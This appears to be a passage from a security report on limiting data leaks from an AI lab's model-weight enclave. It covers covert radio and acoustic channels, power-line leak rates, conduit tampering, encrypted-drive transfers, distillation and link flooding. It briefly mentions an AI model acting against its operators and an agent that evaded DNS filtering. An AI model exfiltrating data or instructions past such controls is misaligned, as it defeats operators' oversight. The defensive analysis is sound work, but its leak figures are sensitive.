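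A secure building does not provide this protection by itself. SL5 facilities follow ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on secure rooms. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that such rooms often rely on their distance from the edge of the site, while the NSA specification requires shielding on all six sides. SL5 adds radio shielding to the building as well, so the racks' shielding is a second layer.

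Metal lines can carry signals past a shield. The US Department of Defense's *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a set of building criteria, requires a non-metallic section in any metal conduit that leaves a classified area. Adamo Security's *What does the Tech Spec say about penetrations in SCIFs and SAPFs?* describes either a similar break or grounding for pipes. Optical fibre conducts no electricity, and a construction specification published by WBDG, a US building-design library, describes it as an effective way to carry data across a shielded boundary without filters. A slow fibre link would therefore be easier to bring out of a shielded rack than a copper serial line.

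Some racks may not be able to meet the full figure, because AI racks need strong airflow, thick power cables and many fibres, all of which require openings. Thiergart and colleagues list a reduced specification among their open questions.

### The MIRI survey

Shielding weakens a signal but does not by itself set a maximum data rate, according to the Shannon–Hartley theorem. In May 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team surveyed what it would take to limit the rate of all hidden signals leaving a data centre.

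In the survey's scenario, a verifier taps a data centre's network cables to check that its owner is keeping to an international agreement on AI. The verifier must also make sure that no data bypasses the taps. The owner may be a state that has agreed to monitoring but will exploit any gap it can use with little risk of being caught. The owner loses if the verifier catches it cheating even once, unlike in ordinary security, where one successful breach defeats the defender.

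The team aims to keep leakage to single-digit kilobits per second, because stopping every signal would cost far more. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking its example 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years.

Without defences, leaks can be much faster. In one experiment the survey cites, researchers used only a computer's ordinary memory chips to transmit 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. That is nearly the speed of a 115,200-baud serial line. Other researchers used purpose-built equipment to send 17 million bits per second as sound through 6 centimetres of steel.

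The proposed defences work in layers:

- Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections protect the defensive equipment itself.
- Inspectors look for hardware that has no legitimate purpose in a server.
- Metal enclosures, filters and physical gaps weaken any signal, and jammers drown it in noise.
- Sensors listen for signals that should not be there. The verifier also controls the jammers, so it can subtract their noise from the readings or switch them off for a moment to listen.

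The team sketches a design in which a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds a group of eight Nvidia racks. Cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank. This gap interrupts both sound in the water and any cable hidden in the pipe. Where fibres leave the enclosure, the verifier's equipment converts the light to electrical signals and back, so no light from the owner's equipment gets out.

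Power cables are the hardest part because a filter has to let the mains current through. According to the survey, commercial filters typically leave a band of several kilohertz open. A 10-kilohertz gap could carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second per cable, depending on the noise. Together, 64 cables could leak 640,000 to 4.3 million bits per second, 6 to 37 times the capacity of the serial line. The team expects jamming combined with sensors to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable.

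The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for each group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of its racks. This range supports the survey's headline estimate of less than 1% of the cluster's cost, but leaves out guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden hardware could destroy about $40 million of equipment, at the survey's price of $4 million per rack.

These conclusions come from a three-week research project, and nobody has built the design. The team calls its claim to have covered every channel a strong one, and expects parties to an agreement to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design.

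### What carries over to ordinary theft

Shielding, filters, gaps and noise reduce how much a hidden transmitter can send, no matter who installed it. A laboratory defending its own building also has advantages that the verifier lacks, because it chooses the equipment, controls access and can shut the machines down at any time.

A thief could shorten the three years by compressing the model. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model would leave in six months at 5 kilobits per second. The team's target also applies to each rack or group of racks separately, and a thief could combine leaks from many of them. A hundred groups leaking 5 kilobits per second each would release 500 kilobits per second, over four times the speed of the serial line. At that rate, an uncompressed 1 TB model would leave in about six months. A laboratory therefore has to add up the leaks from every rack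 that holds the model and count the total against its outbound cap.

The parts of the argument that depend on deterrence carry over poorly. Suppose one rack in ten contains hidden hardware, and inspectors take apart ten racks chosen at random. If they never miss anything, their chance of finding at least one altered rack is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A government with a treaty at stake might well refuse that risk. A thief might accept it, because a 35% chance of getting a frontier model could be worth a great deal, and catching the thief afterwards doesn't recover the weights. The survey also suggests keeping the sensors' true sensitivity secret, so that the owner has to assume they are very sensitive. This may discourage a cautious state, but it does little more to deter someone who is willing to be caught.

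Detection still helps against a thief if it comes early. If a sensor picks up a leak in the first week, the laboratory can shut down the racks before most of a slow transfer has taken place.

### The limiting element as a target

A thief may also attack the slow link itself, by getting a supplier or staff member to swap in a faster device or run a cable around it. Thiergart and colleagues' tamper-protection guidance is about AI chips, so the laboratory has to extend the standard's other physical controls to the link.

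#### Two-person access

Only people with the highest of the standard's five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's engineer, needs a continuous escort, and staff log everything these visitors do.

The standard also requires two people to approve sensitive operations, particularly those involving covered models or their encryption keys, but leaves each organisation to list those operations. Opening, replacing or bypassing the limiting element belongs on that list, as does adding another line beside it. NIST's guidance suggests rotating the approvers so that they have less opportunity to collude.

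This arrangement stops one dishonest employee but not two who work together. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, and they ask whether SL5 will need government help. A state prepared to spend years on an operation might recruit two people, or recruit one and deceive the other.

#### Conduit, seals and alarms

For cables, the SL5 Standard relies on *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), rules that the US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issued to stop people from tapping cables that carry unencrypted secrets. The rules also suit a slow link, because running a faster cable around the limiter requires the same kind of physical access as tapping a cable.

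A hardened conduit is a steel pipe with every joint welded or glued. It stands at least 2.5 centimetres from most walls so that an inspector can see all the way around it. Boxes that staff need to open have a lock or a tamper-evident seal, which is a numbered mechanical seal that should show visible signs if anyone removes it. Inspectors check the seal's number as well as its condition, since an intruder might break one seal and fit another.

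When a conduit carries the most sensitive information, inspectors walk its whole length two to four times a day, depending on the threat, at random times. One to four times a year, they open the boxes and examine everything closely. If they have the equipment, they also compare the cable's electrical behaviour with measurements taken when it was new. One method sends a pulse down the cable and times the echoes, which can reveal a splice or an added device.

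An alarmed conduit replaces the daily walks with sensors that detect break-in attempts. Under the CNSS rules, staff test the alarm daily if the conduit carries the most sensitive information and weekly if it carries information classified Secret. STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), a US defence checklist, still applies the rules and calls for testing at least weekly.

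The rules emphasise detecting an intrusion over preventing it, and allow guards up to 15 minutes to respond. That is too slow for a weight enclave, because a 10-gigabit cable run past the limiter could carry a 1 TB model out in just over 13 minutes. The alarm should therefore cut the outgoing connection automatically.

The SL5 Standard's requirement for protected conduit has two gaps. First, it covers only enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone. An enclave and part of the wider SL5 Network can share one Red Zone, so the slow link between them might never leave it, and a laboratory would have to choose to protect the link. Second, CNSS advises against using protected conduit where the threat is high or critical. The attacker that Thiergart and colleagues describe could reasonably put any site in that category, so conduit should be only one of several protections.

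#### Suppliers and substitutes

An altered device may come from the factory with genuine seals and paperwork. Testing its maximum speed would catch a simple substitution but miss a device that runs at the correct speed until it receives a particular signal, so inspectors also need to compare the internal parts with the design.

NIST points out in its discussion of tamper protection that customised components can make substitutions easier to detect. A laboratory could design its own circuit board for the repeater, with every part visible and no unnecessary parts, so that an inspector could compare it with a photograph. But a custom order lets suppliers identify the customer. Buying standard parts through ordinary distributors, in more batches than the laboratory needs, makes it harder to target a particular device.

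### Bulk transfers on encrypted drives

Some data, such as a copy of a newly trained model for a second enclave, is too large for the slow link. Thiergart and colleagues require anything over the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards", but they do not define those safeguards.

Sending out one 1 TB drive a month moves an average of about 3 megabits per second, 27 times the speed of the serial line the drive replaces. The link's hardware still caps how much data can leave over the network, but the total that can leave the enclave now depends on who handles the drives and the encryption keys.

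A thief who steals an encrypted drive also needs the key to read the model weights on it. But a key is short enough to cross the slow link almost instantly. If the enclave's computers can read the key, an intruder who controls them can send it out, and a thief with the drive can then decrypt the whole model.

Public-key encryption can prevent this. The receiving enclave creates a pair of keys, one that locks data and one that unlocks it. It sends out only the locking key and keeps the unlocking key in hardware that software cannot read, so the sending enclave never has a key that could open the drive. A separate device that the enclave's computers cannot control should do the encrypting. Otherwise an intruder could lock the data with a key of their own.

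The standard's overview describes these as transfers between enclaves, but the control itself does not specify where the drives may go. Read literally, it could allow a drive to carry data from an enclave into the wider SL5 Network, where untested research code runs. A laboratory should allow drives to travel only between enclaves, register each one, and destroy it after use so that no forgotten copy remains.

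The risk of theft also grows with the number of transfers. If each trip had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in theft, four trips a year would give an annual risk of 0.04%. Daily trips, which the standard mentions as a speculative way to train a model across several sites, would raise it to 3.6%. The true chance per trip is unknown. Occasional transfers are also easier to supervise closely than daily ones.

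### Secrets small enough to fit through

Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 should protect research, software, and model inputs and outputs as well as the weights. Much of this other data is small.

| What leaves | Size | Assumption | Time at 115,200 baud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 256 bits | 3 milliseconds |
| Instructions to an outside system | 1 KB | A short script | 0.09 seconds |
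| Research idea | 6 KB | Two pages of text | 0.5 seconds |
| Training program | 2 MB | 50,000 lines of 40 bytes | 3 minutes |
| Large code base | 400 MB | 10 million lines of 40 bytes | 10 hours |
| Answers for training an imitation | 16 GB | 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens | 16 days |

Slowing the link further would not solve the problem of small leaks. To keep two pages of text from getting out within a year, the link would have to carry no more than one bit every 11 minutes.

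#### Keys, code and ideas

Keys need protection that stops anyone from reading them. The SL5 Standard requires the enclave's AI chips to store their keys in a dedicated component that the server cannot access. An intruder who controls the server might still make the chip use a key, but could not copy the key and take it elsewhere.

Source code and research ideas are harder to lock away because people have to work with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes insights as spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of them. RAND considers insights harder to protect than weights, but not impossible to protect. The report identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes five security levels modelled on RAND's levels for weights.

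Much of this material would not cross the slow link, because under SL5 researchers and their experiments are mostly outside the enclave, in the wider network. The outer air gap and the controls on staff therefore have to protect that material.

#### Instructions to outside systems

An intruder in the enclave, or an AI model acting against its operators, could cause harm without stealing anything large. A short message could tell a program outside to delete data, change an experiment or contact someone. DNS requests are also small, so a slow link would not have stopped the agent that got past OpenAI's DNS filtering in September 2026.

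The defence has to be at the receiving end. Under the SL5 Standard, experiments written by AI models run in confined environments with few privileges, which limits what an instruction can do. Important actions, such as changing the software that guards the enclave, should need human approval whatever the message says.

#### Outputs used to train an imitation

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by a version of its R1 model. If the examples average 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, a set that size would take 16 days to cross the serial line as plain text, or 17 hours if compressed to 1.4 bits per token.

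These answers are legitimate traffic, so they would all pass a check that the model really wrote them. The thief doesn't need to send them over the link secretly and can copy them in the wider network after researchers have received them.

An imitation is usually worth less to a thief than the weights, because the thief needs a capable model to start from and the answers teach only the skills they demonstrate. But the gap could be small for a narrow skill the thief wants. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave to save capacity, and this also denies the thief some of the most useful training material. Limiting how many answers each account can request and watching for unusually broad sets of questions would also help keep training material from the thief.

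### Filling the link to block legitimate work

A slow link is easy to fill, so an intruder can halt researchers' work without stealing anything. Suppose 1,000 researchers together need 28 kilobits per second on average, and an intruder's program tries to send 10 megabits per second through the same queue. If the queue treats all data alike, the researchers get about 0.3% of the line, or roughly 320 bits per second, which is just over 1% of what they need.

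Availability is one of the SL5 Standard's stated objectives, so a laboratory has to plan for this. One option is to divide time on the line into fixed slots. If ten groups of machines each get a tenth of the line, a compromised group can waste only its own share. But a busy group cannot borrow unused slots, so a 3 KB page takes 2.6 seconds to send instead of 0.26. A device outside the enclave's control has to assign the slots, because an intruder could change a schedule set by the enclave's own software.

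This protects the link only while most of the enclave is uncompromised. An intruder who controls all of its computers can stop the work by switching them off, with or without a slow link.

Security alarms need a path that the flood cannot block. A separate 300-bit-per-second line would be fast enough for short warnings and would add less than 0.3% to the outbound cap.

When a blocked link stops researchers from working, managers will also come under pressure to weaken the cap by installing a faster line or sending more data out on drives. An intruder might flood the link to create that pressure. The laboratory should decide beforehand never to raise the cap during an incident because the link is full or broken. Staff can instead disconnect the machines causing the flood or switch to an inspected spare that runs at the same speed.
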